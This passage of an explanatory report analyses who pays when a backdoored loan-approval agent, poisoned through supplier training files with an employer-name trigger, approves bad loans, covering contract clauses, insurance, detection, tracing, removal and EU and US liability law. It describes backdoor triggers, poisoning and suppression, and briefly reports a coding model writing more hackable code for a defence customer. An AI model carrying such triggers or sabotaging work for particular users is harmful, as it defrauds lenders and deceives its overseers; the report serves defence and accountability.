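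A better clause would make the modifier responsible for testing the re-tuned model and leave the provider responsible for any fault already in the base model. The provider would have to keep the original checkpoint so an examiner could test both versions. It would also lose an easy defence, so it will probably resist the clause or charge for it.

### What open-weight licences disclaim

Many open-weight models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which software developers have used since 2004. It supplies the work "as is" and excludes the authors' liability unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. Anyone who passes on modified files must mark them as changed, so the next company can see that they were changed but not what data went into the change. A distributor may sell its own warranty, at its own risk.

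Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 also excludes warranties and liability, and it requires users to cover third-party claims against Meta that result from how they use the model. A company that releases a model built on Llama must start the new model's name with "Llama". This rule is meant to protect Meta's brand, but it also helps people trace a model's origin.

Neither licence promises security fixes, warnings or help with a recall. A customer may also be unable to recover losses from the host. If the host limits its liability to the fees a customer has paid, the limit for a free download is zero.

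### Clauses to ask for

The table gives terms that the integrator could seek from the modifier, and the bank from the integrator. The time limits are illustrative.

| Subject | What the supplier agrees to | What it costs the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Identify the base model by its hash, and name every data supplier and any model that wrote training data | Record-keeping, and the loss of some trade secrets |
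| New versions | Give 30 days' notice and keep the old version available while the buyer tests the new one | Running two versions at once |
| Vulnerabilities and poisoning | Warn the buyer within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect a problem | False alarms, and embarrassment before the facts are clear |
| Tests and audits | Allow adversarial tests before acceptance, and let an examiner read the training records after an incident | Staff time and some risk to secrets |
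| Subcontractors | Impose the same duties on its own suppliers | Higher prices, or losing suppliers that refuse |
| Withdrawal | Give six months' notice, keep the last accepted version and help the buyer move to another model | Storage, and staff tied to an old product |

If the 24 hours began only once the modifier had *confirmed* that a model was poisoned, the modifier could delay the warning by investigating slowly. The clause on tests should explicitly permit attacks on the system, since a provider's standard terms may forbid reverse engineering, as Anthropic's do.

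The agencies want buyers to make sure that both direct and more distant suppliers report vulnerabilities. The bank can't enforce that against a data supplier it has no contract with, so each company has to pass the duty on to its own suppliers. OpenAI passes similar duties on to its subcontractors in its *Professional services security measures*. They must record how they deal with each risk. They must also get the customer's written approval before moving its data out of systems the customer manages, and show OpenAI that approval if asked. The integrator could set similar rules for the modifier and extend them to the loan files and the training machines.

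A customer may need six months' notice before a model is withdrawn. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take that long, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anthropic's standard terms let it end a customer's contract with 30 days' notice, which would leave a bank that needed six months to switch without a working agent for about five of them. Nobody should keep running a model for six months if it was withdrawn because of poisoning, so the supplier also needs to keep an earlier version that the bank has already tested.

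Few regional banks can negotiate all this with a large model provider. They have a better chance with the integrator, which wants their business, and the integrator has a better chance with the modifier. If a supplier refuses a clause, the buyer should find out whether the supplier objects to the price or can't do what the clause requires. A modifier that refuses to name its data suppliers may be protecting a trade secret, or it may not know who they are.

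### Audit reports at each hand-over

If 20 integrators each sent their own auditors to the same modifier, its staff would spend most of their time on audits. The cloud industry handles this with SOC 2 reports. An independent auditor examines a company's security controls once, and the company shows the result to its customers. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they existed on one day.

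Wickey Wang proposes a similar system for AI in Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*. Each party would document the controls it is responsible for, and an outside auditor would check the evidence at each hand-over. Wang divides the chain into four layers: companies that make models, companies that build products on them, organisations that use the products, and the teams that set the products up. The last layer is a useful addition because those teams often make important decisions quickly and without a security review.

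The four layers have no clear place for a company like the loan modifier, or for data suppliers and hosts. The modifier would need its own report covering who could edit the loan files, how it secured the training machines and whether it ran the agreed tests. Such a report might cost a ten-person company a good share of its profit on a small contract, although the company could show the same report to every customer.

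An audit report covers working practices, so, like a signature, it can't rule out a backdoor. The integrator should ask for both the report and the model tests, and read the report's list of what the auditor left out.

### What a cap leaves the bank to pay

Suppose a backdoor costs the bank €1 million in bad loans. The modifier's contract limits its liability to €100,000, roughly a year's fees, and the base model's licence disclaims all liability. The integrator has agreed to pass on whatever it recovers from the modifier but to pay nothing itself. The bank therefore recovers €100,000 and bears the remaining €900,000.

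The table shows how other arrangements would change the result. It assumes that the modifier broke a duty in the contract and that the whole loss counts as direct. A deductible is the part of a loss that the insured company pays rather than the insurer.

| Arrangement | Modifier pays | Insurer pays | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 cap | €100,000 | €0 | €900,000 |
| €500,000 cap, and the modifier can afford it | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
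| €500,000 cap, but the modifier has only €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 | €800,000 |
| €500,000 cap, and the modifier has insurance with a €50,000 deductible | €50,000 | €450,000 | €500,000 |
| €100,000 cap, and the bank has insurance with a €100,000 deductible and a €750,000 limit | €100,000 | €750,000 | €150,000 |
| The same, but the bank's policy excludes AI | €100,000 | €0 | €900,000 |

Even with a higher cap, the bank can recover only what the modifier or its insurer can pay. Other terms in the contract can also reduce the amount. If the contract excluded indirect losses and an arbitrator decided that €600,000 of the loss was indirect, the bank could recover at most €400,000, even with a €500,000 cap. The contract should therefore list the losses that count as direct, such as unpaid loans, the cost of reviewing past decisions and the cost of replacing the model.

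If the modifier thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a loss this large, raising the cap from €100,000 to €500,000 adds an expected €4,000 a year, which it could include in the price. But if it sells the same model to 20 banks, one backdoor could hit all of them, and it would owe up to €10 million. A small company might reasonably refuse the higher cap, or ask for an overall limit across all its customers. An overall limit would protect the modifier but could leave each bank with much less than its own contract seems to promise.

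Some liability survives whatever a contract says, but the bank can't count on that to recover an ordinary business loss.

### What insurance may exclude

Insurers also worry about one fault causing thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has since January 2026 offered clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. That cover is mainly for injuries and damage to property, so it probably wouldn't have paid for bad loans anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that include professional liability. It applies to any use of AI and could affect a claim against the modifier.

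Not every insurer uses these exclusions, so the bank has to read its own policy and the modifier's. It should check four things in particular:

- **The definition of AI.** A broad one could exclude the whole agent, including its ordinary software.
- **The kind of event.** A cyber policy might require a break-in, and poisoned files from a regular supplier may not count as one.
- **Promises made by contract.** Many professional liability policies don't pay for liability that a company accepted only by agreement. The modifier's insurer might then refuse to cover the higher cap.
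- **The total limit.** If the modifier has €1 million of cover for the year and 20 banks claim, each gets €50,000 on average.

The bank should ask for the policy wording as well as the certificate, which usually shows the limit but not every exclusion.

### Models that come with no counterparty

A company that downloads a free model may have nobody to negotiate with. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use open-weight models from China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, though Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day.

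The chairmen's concern about tracing applies to any open-weight model. Once downloaded, a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. The chairmen cite Anysphere, which built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A contract clause on the model's origin would have given a customer the right to know this.

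The report also warns of dependence on companies that answer to Beijing. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading hub over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen compare this to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They note that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Their 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. The chairmen would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

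*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when told that the customer was a US defence contractor. The test doesn't show that anyone planted this behaviour. A buyer should still put its own name and country in some of its test prompts, because neutral prompts could miss the difference.

Nearly 200 American startups wrote to the Trump administration in July 2026 to oppose a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026). They argued that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and dozens of other technology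 companies also urged Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban and called for mandatory safety tests on both open and closed models. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the lawmakers' inquiry politically driven.

Most of these parties have money or influence at stake, but the startups' case for narrower safeguards is convincing where a company runs the weights itself. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But a backdoor in the model would remain, so there is still a case for testing the models and restricting them in critical systems.

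A ban would do little about the missing counterparty, because an American model under the Apache licence would still leave the bank with a €900,000 loss. Country labels can also obscure what a model was built from, according to Cisco research cited by Townsend (2026) in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*. The proposed standard for model origins and the bill of materials would help more, because they would apply to models from any country.

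In the loan case, the modifier already has to choose and test the base model. The best fix is for the modifier to also promise to watch for security warnings about the base model and replace it if someone finds a backdoor. The modifier could charge for this, and a buyer comparing the prices of a free base model and a paid one should include that charge.

### A provider that can change the model

A customer of a paid service can hold the provider to a contract, but the provider still controls the model. This became an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon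 declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

A federal appeals court upheld the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing national security work. The finding concerned what Anthropic might do rather than any change it had made. A federal judge in California had already found a parallel designation unlawful, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

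Ordinary customers face a milder version of the same problem. A provider might update a model to fix a security flaw and unintentionally change how it judges loan applications. This can't happen to the loan agent, because the bank runs downloaded weights on its own servers. If the bank used a paid service instead, its contract should name an exact version and give the bank time to repeat its acceptance tests before any switch. The provider will want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if it tells the bank the same day.

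The bank shouldn't rely only on being told when the model changes. It could run the same 200 test applications every night and investigate whenever the decisions changed more than they normally do from one night to the next. If it found an unannounced change, it could send every application to a loan officer until it had tested the new version.

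## Responding to a poisoned model and settling who pays

Suppose a loan officer doing the bank's weekly review notices six approved loans to people with long strings of missed payments. All six applicants gave the same employer, Harbour Lane Holdings. The cause could be a backdoor, an ordinary error or a dishonest employee, and the bank has to limit the damage before it knows which. It can stop the agent in minutes, but it will need help from the modifier and the data supplier to find the source. Even if it finds the source, the bank may not get its money back, because product liability law in the EU and the United States mostly excludes purely financial losses.

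### The first day

CoSAI warns that when an incident spans several layers of an AI system, teams blame each other unless someone has already assigned owners for detection, containment and repair. The bank should own detection and containment, since it runs the agent and sees its decisions. Whoever made the faulty part should repair it, but nobody knows yet who that is. Until that is known, the integrator should coordinate, because it deals directly with both the bank and the modifier.

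The bank first turns off automatic approvals, sends every application to a loan officer and holds any approved loan it hasn't paid out. Keeping the agent running and blocking only applications that mention Harbour Lane might not be enough, because the backdoor might also respond to similar names or to a second trigger. If the agent can run commands or open customer records, the bank also cuts the agent's network connections and changes the passwords the agent used.

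Before anyone restarts or updates the agent, the bank copies the weights, prompts, settings and logs, and hashes the agent's files. If the hash differs from the one the bank accepted, 3e68, someone changed the agent after delivery, and the bank searches its own servers first. If the hash matches, the fault was probably already in the agent when it was delivered.

The bank then takes 20 applications that the agent refused and reruns each one twice, changing only the employer's name. If the agent refuses all 20 with another invented employer but approves 18 with Harbour Lane, the name is clearly causing the approvals. The bank searches its records and finds 94 more loans like the first six, making 100 loans of €10,000 each, or €1 million.

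| Who gives the warning | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Integrator | Within the hour |
| Bank | Its financial supervisor, if the incident is serious enough | Usually the same day |
| Integrator | National response team and ENISA | Within the Cyber Resilience Act's 24 hours |
| Integrator | Modifier, and every other customer using the agent | The same day |
| Modifier | Its other customers, and the data supplier | The same day |
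| Modifier | Provider and host | As soon as tests point to the base model |

The attacker may work for the data supplier, so the modifier should ask a senior manager there to preserve the access logs before other staff hear about the problem. Other banks need the phrase to search their own records, but a fraudster could use it against any bank still running the agent. The companies should therefore warn customers privately first, and warn the public once customers have had time to turn off automatic approvals.

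### Finding the other copies

The modifier knows which companies bought its model, but not necessarily what they did with it. A hash finds only identical copies, so it misses any that someone has re-tuned, merged or converted. Bills of materials help where companies kept them. On public hubs, investigators can search for models that declare the poisoned one as their base, but this depends on honest declarations.

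A lineage test can find some of the others. The tester gives the poisoned model and a suspect the same prompts, counts how often they choose the same next word, and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. If unrelated models agree on about half the prompts and the suspect agrees with the poisoned model on three-quarters, the suspect is probably a descendant. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) evaluated this approach on more than 600 models. The test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified were derived.

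The test only requires sending prompts, so the modifier could run it on a competitor's paid service. But it would miss 10 to 20 of every 100 descendants, and the largest models in the experiment had 4 billion parameters, half the size of the loan model. A model identified as a descendant may also have lost the backdoor, so the descendant's owner still has to repeat the test with the employer's name.

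### Why a fix doesn't reach the next company

Each company works on its own copy of the weights, so a fix at one company doesn't change anyone else's model. In the toy credit model, suppose poison moved the provider's weight on missed payments from −3 to −0.1, and a modifier's ordinary re-tuning then added 0.4, bringing it to 0.3. If the provider releases a corrected model with the weight back at −3, the weight is still 0.3 in the modifier's model and in every agent that uses that model.

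If the modifier kept its adapter separate, it can load the adapter with the corrected base model and get −2.6. In a real model this may work badly, because the adapter learned to adjust the old weights, so the modifier would have to repeat its tests or train a new adapter. If it merged the adapter and kept no copy, it would need the old base model to recover the change. The provider's fix would not remove poison that came from the loan files.

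The first job is therefore to find the faulty part. The modifier runs the 20 applications through the base model alone, then with the adapter, and the integrator runs them through the converted model and the complete agent. If the name has an effect only with the adapter, the fault probably came from the re-tuning, but the base model might have contained a dormant backdoor. To check, the modifier trains an adapter for an unrelated base model on the same loan files. If Harbour Lane gets bad applications approved there too, the files caused the fault.

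### Replacing, retraining or removing the behaviour

| Option | Who can do it | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | Bank and integrator | An earlier version the bank accepted, or time to test a new model | The replacement may contain the same poison |
| Retrain from a clean checkpoint | Whoever trained the faulty part | A checkpoint from before the poison, and clean data | More poison in the remaining data |
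| Remove the behaviour | Anyone who can change the weights | Examples of the trigger | The behaviour may only be hidden |

The bank can go back to its last accepted version if the modifier trained it before the poisoned files arrived. It should still test the old version with the Harbour Lane name first. If every version is suspect, the loan officers will have to make the decisions until the integrator has a replacement.

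Retraining is the best permanent repair here because re-tuning the loan model would take only about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, assuming it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Poison in the provider's web data would be far harder to fix. If it was spread throughout pre-training, there would be no useful clean checkpoint, and training the base model again would take about 500,000 processor-hours, or $1 million at $2 an hour.

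Deleting the 50 Harbour Lane files isn't enough, since whoever planted them could have planted others. The modifier should check the remaining files against the original lender's records, or buy its data elsewhere.

The modifier could try to remove the behaviour by training the model on the 50 files with their labels corrected to "refuse". The known trigger would probably stop working, but Sanderson and colleagues found that clean training could suppress a backdoor without removing it, and it is hard to tell whether a backdoor is gone or only suppressed. The companies should use this repair only as a stopgap while a person approves every loan.

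### Tracing poison to its source

When the phrase is known, tracing can be as simple as a text search. The modifier searches the loan files for "Harbour Lane" and finds 50, all labelled "approve". The dataset's hash matches the supplier's delivery record, so the files were already in the dataset when it arrived. The supplier's access logs may show whose account added them, although an attacker could have used a colleague's password.

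To test whether these files caused the backdoor, the modifier trains ten adapters without them and ten that keep them but leave out 50 random genuine files. If the name triggers the backdoor only in the second ten, that is strong evidence that the files caused it. At 20 minutes a run, the test takes under seven hours on one processor.

A text search won't find a trigger that depends on a topic or a combination of details. Data attribution can help by estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output. In the toy credit model, a poisoned file gives a score of 4 to an applicant with one year in the job and four missed payments, whom the model currently scores at −10. One training step on the file (with a step size of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss) moves the weights from 2 and −3 to 2.14 and −2.44. Another bad applicant, with one year in the job and five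 missed payments, then scores −10.06 instead of −13. A genuine file that the model already scores correctly would leave the weights unchanged.

Attribution methods estimate this effect for every file and rank the files by it. They need the training data and the weights, preferably with the checkpoints saved during training, so the modifier can use them but the bank can't. The ranking suggests which files to investigate but doesn't prove which are responsible, because the estimates can be unreliable in large networks. Also, when fifty similar files share the effect, removing any one of them changes little.

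*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tests whole groups of files to get around this. The method starts from one observed attack and sorts the training examples into groups by their effect on the weights. It then makes the model approximately forget one group at a time. If the attack still works, the method sets that group aside as clean, and it continues until only the poison is left. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned. At those rates, it would find about 48 of the 50 loan files and wrongly flag about one genuine file. But loan agents use language models, which the paper did not test, and the method can't start until someone has caught the attack in progress.

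### When two datasets were harmful only together

Testing one dataset at a time can clear both suppliers if their data caused harm only when combined. An examiner needs four training runs: one with neither suspect dataset, one with each dataset alone, and one with both. Suppose the attack success rates, with one try per test, are as follows.

| Suspect data in the training | Attack success rate |
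|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Supplier A's only | 2% |
| Supplier B's only | 4% |
| Both | 90% |

Removing either supplier's data would have prevented nearly all the harm. In many legal systems, the basic test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, so each supplier's data could count as a cause even though it did little harm by itself.

An examiner can divide the effect between the parties with a Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could join. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 86 if it comes second, an average of 44. B adds 4 points if it comes first and 88 if it comes second, an average of 46. The two shares add up to the full effect of 90 points.

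These shares measure effect, and a court would also have to consider fault. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples made the poison work better, so the formula could assign a large share to a supplier that had done nothing wrong. If one attacker wrote both datasets, how the shares are divided hardly matters. But if one supplier was only careless, the examiner should report the percentages along with what each company knew and checked.

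### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

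Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software now counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. The recitals add that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. They also treat a substantial modification, whether through an update or an AI system's continued learning, as a new supply on the date it happens. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if the integrator substantially modified it in 2027.

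A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that forms part of a product. The base model and the adapter probably qualify, so the companies that made them can be liable alongside the integrator. It is less clear whether the loan files qualify, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and the data supplier could argue that its files shaped the agent without becoming part of it.

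| Party | Likely position | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Manufacturer of the agent | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Modifier | Maker of a defective component, or manufacturer of a substantially modified product | The defect is in a part it didn't change, or comes from the integrator's design |
| Provider | Maker of a component, if it supplies the model commercially | It released free and open-source software outside any commercial activity |
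| Data supplier | Unclear | Its files are information |
| Bank | Not liable as a mere user, but a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on the product | It only used the integrator's product |
| Host | Usually not liable | It only passed on someone else's model |

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. It can avoid that liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it didn't change. This is easier to prove for a car with new brakes and an old engine fault than for a model whose 8 billion weights all changed during re-tuning. A company that trained only a separate adapter has a better argument, because the base weights are unchanged, but a court might still ask whether the adapter activated the backdoor.

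If an attacker exploits a security flaw that makes the product less safe than the public can expect, the manufacturer still owes full compensation. It also can't avoid liability for missing security updates while it is able to supply them. If the integrator knew about the Harbour Lane trigger and left it in place, it could not argue that the danger arose after the sale.

The defence most likely to matter is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. The integrator could argue this defence because no scanner can rule out a backdoor. But the defence is weak here because testing every employer's name in the loan files would have exposed this backdoor. It would be stronger if the trigger had no fixed wording. Finland excludes the defence altogether, while Germany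 keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Getting and using the evidence

The directive doesn't require injured people to explain how a backdoor works, which few could do. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records, while protecting trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile new documents that explain those records. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective.

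The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and an integrator with good test records has a much better chance of succeeding.

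These disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case, so a claimant who sues only the integrator can't use them to get the modifier's training records. It may therefore be worth suing both. The integrator may need those records for its own defence, so its contract with the modifier should give it access to them.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the whole amount from any of them. If the harm is worth €4,000, the injured person can collect it all from the integrator, which can then seek a contribution from the modifier. If the modifier has gone bankrupt, the integrator bears the loss. No contract can reduce what the injured person receives, though contracts can affect how the companies divide the cost.

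The directive specifically allows a company that builds software into its product to waive its claim against a small supplier of that software. A ten-person modifier could ask for such a waiver. The integrator should charge for it or refuse, because granting it would leave the integrator paying for the modifier's mistakes as well as its own.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Countries must pass national laws to put a directive into effect, and many are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Some have since made progress.

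| Country | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania | Adopted |
| Germany | Adopted in October, and applies from 9 December |
| Sweden | A parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 |
| Austria | No government bill before parliament on 4 December |

The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Swedish date comes from *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Austria was delayed, and its public consultation ended only on 12 November (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

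The delays matter because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian injured by a defective agent in late December would probably have to use the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Any claim against the state for its delay would be separate and slow.

### The harms the directive leaves out

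Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

These limits exclude most of the harm a loan agent is likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about financial agents in general, explaining that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but not for money they lose. According to the article, JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive would be far more useful to a patient injured by a poisoned medical model.

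A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, could have helped with some of the excluded harms by making it easier to prove claims against AI companies that had been at fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive the idea. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

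The AI Act sets duties and fines, but a fine doesn't compensate a bank or a borrower, so Kokalari's answer doesn't fill this gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who wants a new European approach. The article also discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain. For now, claims over purely financial losses depend on contracts and on national laws, which vary.

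### Negligence and product liability in the United States

State law governs most claims of this kind in the United States. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) summarises California's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The bill's official analysis (California Legislature, 2025) notes an exception to the extent that injured people brought the harm on themselves.

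Foreseeability is a common obstacle. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Poisoning is easier to foresee than most AI errors, because national security agencies have warned about it and published advice. A modifier that never checked who could edit its loan files would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. One that screened the files and ran the agreed tests would have a good defence even if it missed the backdoor.

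California's AB 316 removes a different excuse by barring a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers the provider, the modifier, the integrator and the bank. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of one another's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, which seems right, because the integrator could still argue that a criminal at the data supplier planted a trigger that no reasonable test would have found.

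Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. A backdoor might count as a manufacturing defect, where a product departs from its maker's intended design. It might also count as a design defect, because every copy has it, and courts in many states would then ask whether a safer design was practical.

Under the usual rule, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker substantially helped build it into a product and that integration made the product defective. A provider whose base model already contained a backdoor could be liable under the first part of the rule. A provider that released a clean model and had no role in the loan agent would probably not be liable for poison the modifier added. It is much harder to say whether a general-purpose model is defective because re-tuning weakens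 its refusals.

### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have decided who pays for harm from a poisoned AI model, and the nearest cases concern other failures. The Air Canada ruling, for example, held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer but did not divide the cost among suppliers.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over defects in the app proceed, including a claim against Google as a component maker. The companies later agreed to settle, so no court made a final ruling on either point. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company selling software to screen job applicants could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers using it. Both were early rulings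 that decided only whether claims could proceed, and neither found a company liable.

Future European cases should be easier to find, because the directive's recitals call for countries to publish their appeal courts' final judgments and for the Commission to collect them in a public database.

### Three claims from one incident

The bank has lost €1 million in bad loans. It can't use the Product Liability Directive because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. In the United States, courts also generally leave financial losses from a defective product to contract law. The bank's best claim is therefore against the integrator under their contract, up to any cap on liability.

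The bank can also pursue the borrowers, who still owe the money, and anyone it can prove took part in the fraud. A negligence claim against the data supplier, with which the bank has no contract, would be difficult in many places. German law, for example, allows claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness only in limited situations, but it allows a claim against someone who deliberately causes such a loss in a way that offends public morals. Tracing the poison to a particular employee could therefore matter more to the bank than tracing it to a company.

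Suppose the same poisoned files also trained the agent to refuse creditworthy applicants who work for one real employer. One rejected applicant borrows €10,000 elsewhere for three years at 12% interest instead of 7%, and pays about €840 more. The directive covers neither that loss nor discrimination. The applicant would have to complain to the bank and seek a remedy under data protection, consumer credit or equality law.

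Under EU data protection law, people can claim compensation for actual harm caused by a breach of its rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under those rules, if a lender relies heavily on the score. US federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit and bans discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. Working for a particular company isn't one of those grounds, so the applicant would have to show that the backdoor mainly affected a protected group or that the bank gave false reasons, and either would be hard to prove without the bank's logs.

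The third person has a much better claim under the directive. Suppose the bank offers an app, under its own brand, in which the agent collects payslips from a customer's online folder. A second trigger makes the agent delete the folder, which contained family photographs and the accounts of the customer's small business. Recovering the photographs costs €900. The customer can claim that amount, but nothing for the accounts, because the directive excludes data used for work. If the customer had a free backup of the photographs, there would be no financial loss to claim. Whether the customer can also claim for distress over lost photographs depends on national law.

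The customer could claim the €900 from the integrator, or from the bank because the bank's brand is on the app. If the modifier's adapter caused the deletion, the customer could also claim from the modifier. An American customer's claim would be less certain, because it isn't settled whether lost data counts as damage to property. If the bank pays the European customer, national law or an agreement may let it take over the customer's claim and recover the €900 from the integrator, even though it can't use the directive to recover any of its €1 million.
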